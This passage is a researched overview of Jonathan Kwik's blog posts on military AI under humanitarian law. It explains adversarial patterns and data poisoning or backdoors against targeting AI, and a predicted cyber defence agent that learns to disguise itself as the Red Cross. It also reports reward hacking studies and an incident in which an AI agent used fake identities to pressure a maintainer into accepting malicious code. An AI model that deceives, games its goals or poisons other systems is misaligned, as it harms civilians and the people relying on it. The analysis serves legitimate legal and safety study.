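# Jonathan Kwik's legal blog posts on military AI and the law of targeting

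## What has Kwik written on the legal blogs, and which rules of war does it rest on?

Jonathan Kwik is a legal scholar at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. He writes about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), and most of his work concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. IHL consists of the treaties and customary rules that limit how parties fight a war, regardless of who started it. Besides journal articles and a book, Kwik has written short posts for legal blogs, where academic and military lawyers test their arguments on each other.

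According to his Asser Institute staff profile (*Dr Jonathan Kwik*), Kwik taught international law in Semarang, Indonesia, from 2016 to 2019 and now works in ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research project on the ethical, legal and social aspects of military AI. He received his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in February 2024 with a dissertation on how commanders can lawfully use AI weapons, and published it later that year as a book, *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*. He is also on the team drafting a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, a project dated 2025 to 2027.

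### The posts

Between March 2024 and January 2026 Kwik published four posts on three blogs.

- On 28 March 2024 Kwik, Kihara-Hunt and Thynne published "From theology to technology" on Humanitarian Law and Policy, the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They asked what academics can do to promote IHL in Asia and the Pacific.
- On 11 October 2024 Kwik, writing alone, published *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) on Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. His question was when tricking an enemy's AI counts as an attack.
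- On 5 December 2025 Kwik and Wiese (2025), in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, took up on the same blog the possibility that a defensive AI system might learn to fake Red Cross status.
- On 14 January 2026 Hendrik Mathis Drößler and Kwik published *Hague, We Have a Problem* (2026) on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. They asked which rules would govern a war against aliens.

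The University of Amsterdam's list of Kwik's publications, which runs into 2026, includes no later blog posts, but it also leaves out the two posts on Articles of War.

Unlike the other posts, the ICRC post has little to do with AI. Kwik, Ai Kihara-Hunt and Kelisiana Thynne write that Asia and the Pacific has the fewest ratifications of IHL treaties, and that governments there often decline to label armed conflicts as such. Some people in the region reject IHL as a Western or Christian import. The authors want academics to act as "IHL ambassadors" who can answer that objection with local sources: Islamic law, Buddhist views on violence, the ethics of war in the *Mahabharata*, and the detailed rules of war among Moluccan tribes. They rely on ICRC research into fighters' behaviour, which found that the law influences conduct more when combined with its underlying values than on its own. AI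 comes up mainly in three sample questions of the kind a field commander has no time to consider. One, which anticipates the October 2024 post, is who is accountable for the deaths if someone poisons an AI system so that it mistakes civilians for soldiers. The authors also recommend regional law journals, especially the Asia-Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law, on whose board of experts Kwik sits.

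Kwik and colleagues cite expert manuals, such as the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, as evidence that academics can shape the law. In these manuals, specialists set out how existing treaties and custom apply to a new technology. The manuals do not bind states, but some armed forces use them as reference works. The Asser Institute's *PhD researcher Jonathan Kwik sparks debate on AI weapons with groundbreaking dissertation* (2024) reported that Kwik was already calling for a manual covering autonomous weapons when he received his doctorate. He thought that existing law needed reinterpretation and that new laws were unnecessary. Less than a year later, on 15 January 2025, drafting began on the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* under Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts. The Lieber Institute expects the project to run into 2027,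 while the Centre for International Law in Singapore, which contributes to the manual, gives 2028 as the end date in its *AI Law and Governance*.

Scholars, including Kwik's colleagues at the Asser Institute, disagree about whether reinterpreting existing law is enough. His Asser colleague Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, urged states to act on a treaty at a United Nations conference in Geneva that November. He argues that present law governs human decisions and fits badly with weapons whose inner workings are opaque. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, are closer to Kwik's view. They argue that AI changes the conditions in which the law operates without making it obsolete. Koene (2024), in *UvA PhD student*, an interview for the University of Amsterdam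 magazine Folia, quotes Kwik as not ruling out international agreements on the use of certain autonomous weapons. In the posts, however, he and his co-authors work almost entirely with existing rules and argue about how their wording should be read.

### The rules of targeting

Most of those rules are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. AP I applies mainly to wars between states. In civil wars and other fighting against armed groups, customary law imposes much the same duties on anyone choosing a target.

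Under Article 49(1), an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. This is broader than the everyday sense, so a soldier who shoots back from a trench is attacking, as is a crew that fires on an approaching column to save its own position. Putting up a smokescreen, an example Kwik gives, is not in itself an attack. Whoever carries out an attack takes on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, treats firing a missile as the clear case. The cases become hard when the other side interferes with the missile's AI in flight. Boothby reports that Kwik has won funding for a research project on defences against enemy AI.

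Distinction is the duty to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI applies this test to technology companies. Their premises start out as civilian objects, but a company's infrastructure becomes a military objective if a warring party uses it to contribute effectively to its military action and putting it out of action would give the other side a definite advantage.

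A strike on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of AP I prohibits an attack if the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no formula for comparing deaths, property damage and military gains. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that goes unforeseeably wrong may still have been lawful, and a reckless strike may have been unlawful even if it hurt nobody.

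Precautions are the practical steps that put the other duties into effect. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. For example, a commander who may lawfully bomb an arms depot beside a school may have to wait until the children have gone home. Article 58 requires the side under attack to keep its military objectives away from its own civilians as far as feasible.

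Kwik told Koene that this body of law is very technology-neutral, so the same duties apply to guns, missiles, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He added that its terms are open to interpretation, for example on how far ahead of a bombing an attacker must warn civilians.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system processes data to assist a person, who makes the military decision. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* gives the example of DefGPT, a counterpart to ChatGPT that the Dutch army is developing to help its operators in wartime.

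Whether software only advises or picks targets itself affects when a person applies the targeting rules. An officer advised by software can examine the proposed target and refuse it before anyone fires. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon decides earlier and with less information, because the weapon will pick its targets later, within an area and period the commander has set. Questions of distinction and proportionality, which usually concern one building or vehicle, then cover everything the weapon might encounter. For software that only advises, the ICRC identifies a different danger, over-reliance, in which the officer can still refuse targets but stops doing so.

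Kwik's working definition in the Folia interview was looser than the ICRC's. He called a weapon autonomous if it leaves a crucial part of the decision-making, such as the use of force, to AI, and said that armies at the time used only weapons that came close. His examples included the Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, and the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that steers itself to its target. The Harpy fits the ICRC's definition well, but the Javelin does not, because a gunner picks the tank. Armies are no longer limited to weapons that come close. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones, with AI identifying the targets, killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

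Neither kind of system has legal duties. The ICRC holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Kwik told Koene that responsibility lies primarily with the commanding officer, who controls the deployment and adjusts settings such as the precision of target selection. He allowed for exceptions, for instance a racist programmer who has caused the system to target certain ethnic groups.

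### A worked example: the alien ship over The Hague

Drößler and Kwik apply these rules in a science fiction story. The survivors of a lost planet arrive over Europe in a ship several kilometres long and enter Dutch airspace. The ship's weapons destroy airbases and radars but spare civilians. In a war room in the basement of the Peace Palace, Commander Asser, the head of the Earth Strategic Defence Command, wants to strike back and asks her legal adviser, Colonel Tobias, what she may hit. Together their names form that of Tobias Asser, the Dutch jurist after whom Kwik's institute is named.

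They begin with the type of conflict. An international armed conflict is one between states. Tobias points out that statehood traditionally requires territory as well as a people and a government, so a ship's crew cannot declare itself sovereign. He recalls a court that rejected the "state" someone had proclaimed on an old oil platform. But he hesitates because Tuvalu and other island countries are working on treaties that would preserve their statehood after the sea has covered their land. Asser impatiently rules out an international conflict because the ship has no borders and nobody has recognised it. Tobias then turns to Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which covers armed conflicts "not of an international character". It applies if the violence is intense enough and the non-state side is organised enough to count as a party. Tobias concludes that heavy firepower and a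 clear chain of command meet these conditions.

The conclusion is defensible, though the lack of recognition proves less than Asser thinks, since on the prevailing view a state can exist before others recognise it. Her ruling also settles less than the two of them suppose. Even if the ship were a state, it would not be a party to the Geneva Conventions or AP I, so most of the humans' duties would come from customary law, which requires distinction, proportionality and precautions in both types of conflict. The classification would still matter greatly to captured aliens, because fighters can be prisoners of war only in an international conflict. It would also matter to Asser, who worries aloud about ending up before the International Criminal Court, because that court's statute makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only in international conflicts.

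Asser and Tobias then discuss whether the aliens are persons. Asser thinks it obvious that she may shoot their fighters, and proposes to treat everyone else on board as objects, like animals or infrastructure. Tobias concedes that the letter of the law seems to support her, since the drafters of IHL had human beings in mind when they wrote about pregnancy, families and separate quarters for male and female prisoners. He adds that the emus in the Australian army's campaign against them would not have been protected as persons even if the shooting had amounted to an armed conflict. But the aliens seem sentient and have a culture, so he wonders whether the legal definitions should change. Asser answers that they have shown no "individual human behaviour", and declares them civilian objects.

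AP I contains no such behavioural test. Article 50 defines a civilian as any person outside the listed categories of fighters but leaves "person" undefined, so the text does not settle the question. Her ruling also conflicts with the one she made a minute earlier, when she accepted that the aliens were an organised party to an armed conflict, with commanders who plan and coordinate. Objects cannot be a party to a conflict. If the fighters have enough agency to wage a war under Article 3, she needs to explain why their families are not persons, and she does not do so.

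Tobias warns that if she is right, the proportionality calculation would shift dramatically and striking the ship would become militarily straightforward. He is correct about the shift but overstates the result. Civilian objects are also immune from direct attack, and damage to them counts in the proportionality assessment alongside death and injury. Commanders do give property less weight than lives, so the new label would reduce the weight of the harm, but not to zero, least of all here, where the "objects" are the entire remnant of a civilisation and everything it owns. Neither character mentions that if a ship kilometres long came down on the Netherlands, it would also kill humans, whose status nobody doubts and whose deaths belong in the calculation.

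Finally, Asser argues that the ship is "one structure, one system" and that nobody can separate the fighters from the non-fighters inside it. She says she will regard it as a single military objective unless Tobias gives her a legal reason not to. Tobias recommends striking the smallest separable military parts. The scene ends after she notes his advice.

She puts the burden on the wrong side, because Article 57 requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Time pressure narrows what is feasible but doesn't remove the duty. Article 51(5)(a) also forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives as though they were one when they lie in a town or a similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects. She has not looked for the facts that determine whether that prohibition applies. Her side has intercepted a burst of signals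 before each alien strike, which suggests a transmitter or command post that her forces might locate and hit by itself.

If the ship is indivisible, the law becomes less certain. Lawyers already disagree about apartment blocks in which fighters occupy one floor. Some regard the whole building as a military objective, others only the part in military use. On either view, the attacker must count the civilians in the other flats. Asser's rulings are most harmful here because, if the non-fighters are objects and the ship with all its contents is one military object, that would leave nothing on board to be weighed. This does not follow even on her own terms. The paintings in a museum do not become military objectives because a sniper has taken over the roof, and their loss still counts as damage to civilian objects.

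Tobias compares the debate about the aliens to the discussion of whether AI could one day be recognised as more than an object, though he says the aliens' presumably natural intelligence might count in their favour. In their commentary on the story, Drößler and Kwik ask more broadly whether future interpretations of the law could include sentient non-human entities, but they leave the question unanswered. The Asser Institute's *What law applies when the alien worldship attacks?* (2026) identifies implications for the regulation of autonomous weapons. The link is thin for now, because current IHL treats an AI system as an object and a soldier who destroys an enemy drone has no legal duties towards the drone itself.

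Drößler and Kwik chose fiction because, in their experience, lawyers who discuss a real war often withdraw from the conversation or divide along political lines, and an invented war eases that tension. It also lets a teacher change the facts freely to find out where a rule stops working. Their evidence comes from their own conversations in conference corridors and at dinners, where even tired participants livened up, and they did not compare the story with any other way of teaching. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has also used invented cases. Its *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) consists of realistic operations with autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about compliance with IHL. Realistic cases give a legal adviser answers that apply more directly to the next operation, but they also bring back some of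 the political tension that Drößler and Kwik set their story in space to avoid.

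## When does tricking an enemy's AI count as an attack?

Kwik's October 2024 post on Articles of War opens with a hypothetical case. A state called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday the guns kill dozens of civilians walking home from the market, all carrying toy turtles that a vendor had handed out that morning. After a media outcry, Alpha withdraws the guns. Weeks later its investigators conclude that its enemy, Beta, had 3D-printed the turtles and deliberately given them to the villagers. A pattern on the shells made the guns' software classify the turtles as rifles and the people holding them as combatants.

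Kwik calls this kind of countermeasure an "adversarial", meaning that it exploits a weakness in an opponent's AI to make it err. Kwik asks whether Beta carried out an attack by handing out the turtles, even though it fired no shot and all the deaths came from Alpha's guns. The answer matters because only an attacker has to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain.

### The experiment behind the story

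Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a real turtle of this kind, which they described in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Engineers already knew that small changes to a picture could make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give a wrong answer, but the effect usually disappeared when the camera moved or the light changed. The MIT team computed surface patterns that kept fooling a classifier over a wide range of simulated viewpoints and lighting, and printed two of them on solid objects. They randomly chose "rifle" as the wrong answer for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball. Then they took 100 photos of each object and ran them through Inception-v3, a Google classifier.

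The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. Without the patterns, it labelled both objects correctly every time. The team also tested 200 patterned objects in simulation, where the classifier gave the intended wrong label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, though the rate was much lower for some patterns.

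Kwik's journal article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) traces such errors to how developers train these systems. They give the software hundreds of labelled pictures of tanks rather than a description of one, and it learns to rely on whatever features go with the label, including some that mean nothing to a person. A bumper sticker may therefore make a model fail even if a snowstorm doesn't.

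An adversary can exploit this by putting the right pattern in front of the camera, or in advance by "poisoning" the training data. Kwik compares poisoning to secretly adding a line to a squad's training that tells soldiers to rush to the centre of any red-carpeted room. Their commander would notice nothing until the squad came across a red carpet. If the adversary can also produce the trigger at will, it has what engineers call a backdoor.

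Kwik wrote that the turtle massacre could happen with 2024 technology, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. The researchers had full access to the classifier's internal calculations, and Beta would need similar access to Alpha's software or a good substitute for it. A sentry gun must also find a person in a street and decide whether that person is armed, which is a different task from labeling photos of a single object. And the success rate against a classifier from 2015 is weak evidence of the rate against a weapon built today.

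Weapons that misidentify objects may still be a problem, however. On 7 May 2026 a Ukrainian drone that had strayed out of Russia exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* considers it conceivable that Russian jamming forced the drone to rely on its onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian terminal for a similar-looking Russian one. If so, an ordinary resemblance was enough to mislead the AI, without any special pattern.

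### Why an army would use one

Kwik expects adversarials to spread because military AI is spreading and armies always look for ways to counter what the other side uses. He gives the example of Ukraine, which developed an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones. Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. Adversarials are also cheap. Beta needed a 3D printer and a talented technical team, but no AI weapons of its own, so poor insurgents could use the same method against a rich army.

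He lists six things that an adversarial could do for its user:

- hide its forces, for instance with uniform patches that stop an autonomous tank from detecting soldiers, who can then walk up and destroy it;
- immunise its forces legally, with sunglasses that make the tank classify them as Red Cross staff;
- cause friendly fire, by poisoning the tank's software so that it takes its own side's tanks for the enemy's;
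- redirect violence towards civilians, as Beta did to discredit the occupier;
- exploit the enemy's legal duties, by making a surveillance system report dozens of non-existent civilians around a target so that a strike looks disproportionate;
- make the enemy lose faith in its system and withdraw it, as Alpha did.

The Ukrainian example is weaker evidence than the list, because muffling an engine is an old countermeasure that doesn't exploit anything peculiar to machine learning. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, a 2025 post on Articles of War, is better evidence that soldiers and officials will want adversarials. It urged the United States to covertly poison its adversaries' AI systems to gain a decisive advantage.

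### Control without a controller

Most countermeasures don't change who is legally the attacker. If a smokescreen sends Alpha's missile astray, Alpha is still the attacker. But if Beta hacks Alpha's drone and uses it to shoot civilians, Beta takes on the attacker's duties. Kwik draws on Rule 45 of the 2020 Oslo Manual, written by a group of experts. Under this rule, someone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long.

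An adversarial input tricks an AI without anyone taking over its controls. Beta never steered the sentry guns, and Alpha, which had switched them on, could not have noticed the pattern. Each can plausibly say it lacked the control needed to take precautions, so Kwik fears that neither will take any.

A party that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, direct its operations only at military objectives, and protect the civilians under its control as far as feasible. Kwik thinks these rules would forbid an adversarial that would obviously send a weapon on a rampage in a crowded street. But they don't require a proportionality assessment or the detailed precautions that Article 57(2) of AP I imposes on attackers.

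The Oslo experts also held an adversary responsible for interference short of full control if it knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at targets of its choice, or if it intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. An adversary that merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate may breach the general duties just described, but, as Kwik reads the experts, the attacker's duties stay with the system's owner. Kwik would shift those duties to the adversary in that case too, because even a careful owner often cannot detect an adversarial before it takes effect, so the adversary may be the only party able to protect anyone.

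### The five strategies

Kwik classifies adversarials by what the adversary wants and what it knows. A false positive is a target that the AI wrongly detects, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. He borrows his categories for the adversary's state of mind from criminal law. Someone acts purposely if harm is the aim, knowingly if they are virtually certain that harm will follow, and recklessly if they think it highly probable.

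| Strategy | What the adversary wants | State of mind about harm to the owner's forces | State of mind about harm to civilians | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on its owner's forces | Purposeful | Knowing, reckless or none | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Knowing, reckless or none | Purposeful | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | Knowing, reckless or none | Knowing, reckless or none | If the adversary can reasonably foresee the harm |
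| False negative | The system misses the adversary's forces | None | None | No, unless serious damage to the owner's military capacity is enough |
| Random drop | The system makes more errors of any kind | Reckless or none | Reckless or none | If the adversary can reasonably foresee the harm |

The turtles cause a civilian false positive, meaning that Alpha's AI mistakes civilians for military targets. Beta wanted the villagers dead, so handing out the toys was an attack carried out through Alpha's guns. Beta thereby violated the ban on attacking civilians in Article 51(2), and those responsible may have committed a war crime under Article 85(3)(a).

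Suppose Beta instead makes Alpha's drones detect tanks where there are none, so that the drones waste ammunition while Beta's column advances. Beta does not care what the drones hit, which makes this an agnostic false positive. It would probably not be an attack if the drones were over empty fields. If they are over a city, Beta can foresee that some shots will hit civilians, so it must assess proportionality and do what it can to reduce the risk.

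The uniform patches cause a false negative, which makes the tank less violent. On Kwik's main reading, putting them on is not an attack. If the soldiers then blow up the tank, that is an ordinary attack, and the usual legal duties apply.

Timing can affect whether the trick counts as an attack. If an adversary poisons a system so that it fires more readily, but the owner won't decide where to use it until next month, Kwik considers the harm too remote to foresee. The adversary may still have breached its duty of constant care. A backdoor is the adversarial technique most likely to qualify as an attack, because the adversary chooses the moment and the circumstances.

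In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore praises Kwik's treatment but writes that adversarials "can be thought of just as camouflage". That description fits the patched uniforms but not the toy turtles, which draw fire onto bystanders. White agrees that poisoning data during a war may be an attack if the poisoner can reasonably expect injury or damage. He is more concerned about peacetime, when he thinks most poisoning happens. IHL does not yet apply then, and a later war does not bring the earlier act under it. Kwik's table does not cover peacetime poisoning, because the rule it interprets binds only the parties to an armed conflict.

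### Can a toy be an act of violence?

An attack has to be an act of violence, and a toy is not violent in itself. Kwik replies that since the arrival of cyberattacks, which are also harmless in themselves, lawyers have increasingly looked at whether the effects are violent. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, likewise describe violent consequences as the conventional test. They found 24 states that mention "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Six require physical harm or something comparable, twelve also include at least some operations that disable a system without damaging it, and six leave the question open.

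The turtle example counts as an attack on either view, because people died. The disagreement matters more for false negatives, where the AI fails to detect a real target. If disabling a system can be an attack, then poisoning a tank's software so that it detects nobody might be one too. Wearing patches on uniforms is less likely to count, since the tank still works against everyone without them. The answer makes little practical difference, because a weapon that fails to detect its targets seldom endangers civilians.

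The words "against the adversary" in Article 49(1) are a bigger problem for the framework. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27* considers several cases in which one state interferes with another's missiles. In one, the defender hacks a missile and sends it into a neighbourhood in the attacker's country. The Toolkit concludes that this is a new attack, as van Benthem (2021) had in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces*. In another, the defender nudges a missile towards its own civilians to accuse the enemy of a war crime. The Toolkit concludes that this is not an attack under IHL, because the victims are under the defender's own control, but that it violates their right to life under human rights law.

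The turtles still count as an attack on that reading, even if the villagers are Beta's citizens, because Alpha controls the occupied town. But if Beta had tricked an Alpha drone into killing people in a town that Beta still held, it would be an attack by Beta under Kwik's table, which doesn't depend on who controls the victims, but not under the Toolkit. His historical example of an agnostic false positive raises the same difficulty. In the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence, which led German bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods in England. Under Kwik's table, Britain could count as having attacked its own people if it foresaw the result.

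### Deflecting a weapon

William Boothby, who commented on a draft of Kwik's article, takes a narrower view of what makes a defender an attacker. He does not regard it as an attack when a defender turns a weapon away without choosing what it will hit instead, which he calls a "parry". In August 2026 he wrote on Articles of War that a defender who takes complete control of a weapon and uses it to cause harm probably does become an attacker, but that one who merely deflects it probably does not. Kwik agrees that there is no attack if the defender cannot tell what will happen. They differ over a defender who knows that a deflected weapon is likely to hit civilians but does not want it to.

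Maxime Nijs of Ghent University agrees with Kwik on this point in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). In his scenario, a state jams satellite-guided drones heading for its military headquarters, and one of them veers into an apartment building. Nijs considers the jamming an attack because the state could foresee physical harm. He adds that it was an attack on the drones, which are military objectives. The deaths in the building are incidental harm, which the state had to weigh against the benefit of stopping the drones.

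This answers an obvious objection, that Kwik's test would leave defenders helpless. They may keep jamming unless the expected civilian harm is excessive or a safer defence is feasible. But Nijs also concludes that the state that launched the drones need not count the civilians endangered by the jamming in its own proportionality assessment. If the same holds for adversarials, treating the adversary as the attacker means that the system's owner need not count the civilians endangered by the adversarial.

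### Proving what the adversary intended

Kwik and Boothby both admit that a test based on state of mind is difficult to apply after the event. Kwik would infer purpose from the technique used. For example, a backdoor gives such precise control that whoever triggered it almost certainly wanted the result. Much of this evidence would have to come from the system's owner, who is probably the only party able to examine it. Kwik therefore urges owners to keep proper records, but an owner whose guns have just killed civilians has a strong incentive to blame an enemy trick.

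He also answers that the framework is mainly for commanders who act in good faith and want to know their duties beforehand. That aim is reasonable, but the framework does not restrain Beta.

Purpose matters less than this discussion suggests, because Beta would still be the attacker even if it claimed that it only wanted the guns to waste ammunition. The turtles would then be an agnostic false positive, but anyone could foresee deaths if Beta gave villagers toys that the guns would classify as rifles. Beta's purpose would affect which rule it had broken and whether a court could convict anyone of deliberately attacking civilians.

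Foresight is often easier to prove. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that reached Latvia in May 2026, but the diversion may have been a by-product of Russia's defences. Just Security argues that by then the Russian operators must at least have known of the risk, because Ukrainian drones had already strayed into the Baltic states in March. That argument is about the law of neutrality, but a prosecutor could reason the same way about an adversarial that someone had used before.

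### What the system owner still owes

Under Article 51(8), Beta's violations would not release Alpha from its duties towards civilians. Kwik writes that the owner must make its systems resilient, monitor them, and intervene when they become dangerous. These duties cover only adversarials that the owner could have foreseen and identified. An owner who carelessly approves a model built from unsafe data has a much weaker defence than one whose enemy planted a backdoor despite every reasonable safeguard. Kwik illustrates the danger by pointing out that the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drone software.

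On this standard, Alpha should have tested its guns against patterned objects in general, because the experiment had been public for years, but nobody could expect it to know about these particular turtles. It is uncertain how firm the duty is. The Cyber Law Toolkit argues that Article 57 can require a state to secure its missiles against hackers, but concedes that no explicit state practice supports this yet. Nijs suggests that an owner who knows about the enemy's jamming and does nothing feasible to protect its weapons might even breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

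The duty becomes much clearer after a first incident. Asser Institute's *[New publication] 'Iterative assessment'*, which summarises a later chapter by Kwik, explains that first failures may be unavoidable, but that armed forces must prevent them from happening again once they know the risk. Alpha withdrew its guns because of the media, but if it had left them running unchanged until the next market day, it would probably have broken the law itself, whatever Beta had done.

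### An intruder in the swarm

Kwik's post ends with cases that his framework handles less well. One is the corrupted decision-support system, where a person still makes the final decision. Another is the drone swarm without central control, whose behaviour emerges from the messages the drones exchange. An adversary could insert a drone that sends false messages, and the effects might be so chaotic that neither side could predict them. Kwik classifies this as a random drop, which is an attack only if the adversary can foresee the harm. He concedes that his method has difficulty determining who is primarily responsible in this case.

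Most such cases would still involve an attacker. If the swarm is armed and its owner has sent it against a target, the owner is attacking. If the swarm only gathers information, whoever uses that information to fire has to verify the target first. But the law requires only feasible precautions, so when nobody can predict the effects, civilians might die without either side breaking a rule.

One remedy would be to judge the adversary by what it does know, which is that it is making a weapon unpredictable. The Cyber Law Toolkit takes this approach to the right to life of people under a state's own control: a state that hacks a missile in flight, with no guarantee of controlling it afterwards, cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Applied to Article 49, this approach would make an adversary the attacker if it disrupted an armed swarm over a city, but not over the open sea. Kwik does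 not go that far, though one of his examples comes close. He imagines an adversarial that makes a convoy's automatic defences unreliable in towns, and concludes that the adversary can expect civilian casualties but cannot say who will be hit or when.

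## Does it break the law when an AI fakes protected status, or is fooled by it?

People planned the trick with the toy turtles, but in a December 2025 post, Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs Mercury Autonomous Systems, consider a military AI system that finds an unlawful trick by itself. Their example is a cyber defence agent, a program that detects attacks on a network and chooses the response without waiting for a person. They know of no earlier legal objection to using AI purely for cyber defence, since an agent that only protects and restores its own network seems harmless. But they worry that such an agent might learn to pose as the Red Cross.

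### How an agent could arrive at the disguise

The argument depends on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains points for putting a mug in the sink and loses points for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to do the job, so it tries things and repeats what scored well.

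Network defence works the same way, as Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which came out of a workshop with 25 experts. At each step the agent picks an action, such as scanning or restoring a machine, from a list, then receives a score and some information about the network. The developers might deduct two points when an attacker takes over a machine, deduct one when the agent restores it, and add 0.1 when the agent does nothing. Over many rounds the agent learns which choices give the highest total.

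Kwik and Wiese's prediction has four steps:

1. The armed forces reward the agent for reducing the number of successful attacks and let it find the means.
2. From records of past attacks, or from texts on the internet about the Red Cross's protection, the agent learns that attackers tend to spare ICRC systems.
3. Its permitted actions already include decoys, such as a honeypot, a fake system that wastes an intruder's time. It can make a decoy look like another organisation's system.
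4. A law-abiding opponent will attack a network less if it looks like the ICRC's, so the agent adopts that disguise without any instruction.

They call the last step "mathematically straightforward". They argue from what such systems can already do and report no experiment.

### What the trials support

Agents do learn to rely on decoys. In CAGE Challenge 2, a competition run by Australian defence scientists, entrants trained agents to defend a simulated factory network. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) compared three very capable agents in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. Two used many decoys, while the third preferred to find and remove the intruder. The organisers deducted points for compromised machines and disruptive repairs but not for decoys. A decoy took one time step to set up, and the attacker usually needed at least two to recognise it. One agent varied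 its decoys according to the attacker. But the agents chose from a list of decoys that people had written, each imitating a piece of software such as a web server, so no agent could have invented a Red Cross disguise.

Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained a defender on eight machines running real software. After three days, its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. One of the two scripted attackers abandoned a machine at the first sign of a trap, which the defender could exploit. This attacker resembles the law-abiding opponent in step 4, but it was scripted to be cautious, not to obey the law. The defender had only two kinds of decoy, and it learned when and where to place them, not what they should imitate.

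An agent trained like this could discover the Red Cross trick only if its developers had given it a Red Cross disguise and a simulated attacker that spares the Red Cross. It would not read about the ICRC online, because, as Hicks and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning does not rely on prior human knowledge. Armies probably don't use such agents yet. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

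Step 2 makes more sense for an agent built on a large language model, which already knows what the Red Cross is and can write a convincing website. There is also better evidence that such systems find means their developers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models, without any training for the task, scored well on the stated goal but badly on hidden safety goals. In August 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. This case comes closest to the prediction because the agent adopted false identities to complete its task, but it was attacking rather than defending, and the people it invented had no special legal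 protection.

Broader collections of evidence help less. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 cases of AI systems finding surprising solutions, but they selected the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated strategic deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) as only "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the studies' artificial settings, not a low probability of these behaviors, and the review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

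On this evidence, the prediction is credible for a language-model agent that can publish its own websites, but far-fetched for the reinforcement learning defenders in these trials.

### Posing as the Red Cross, a civilian or the enemy

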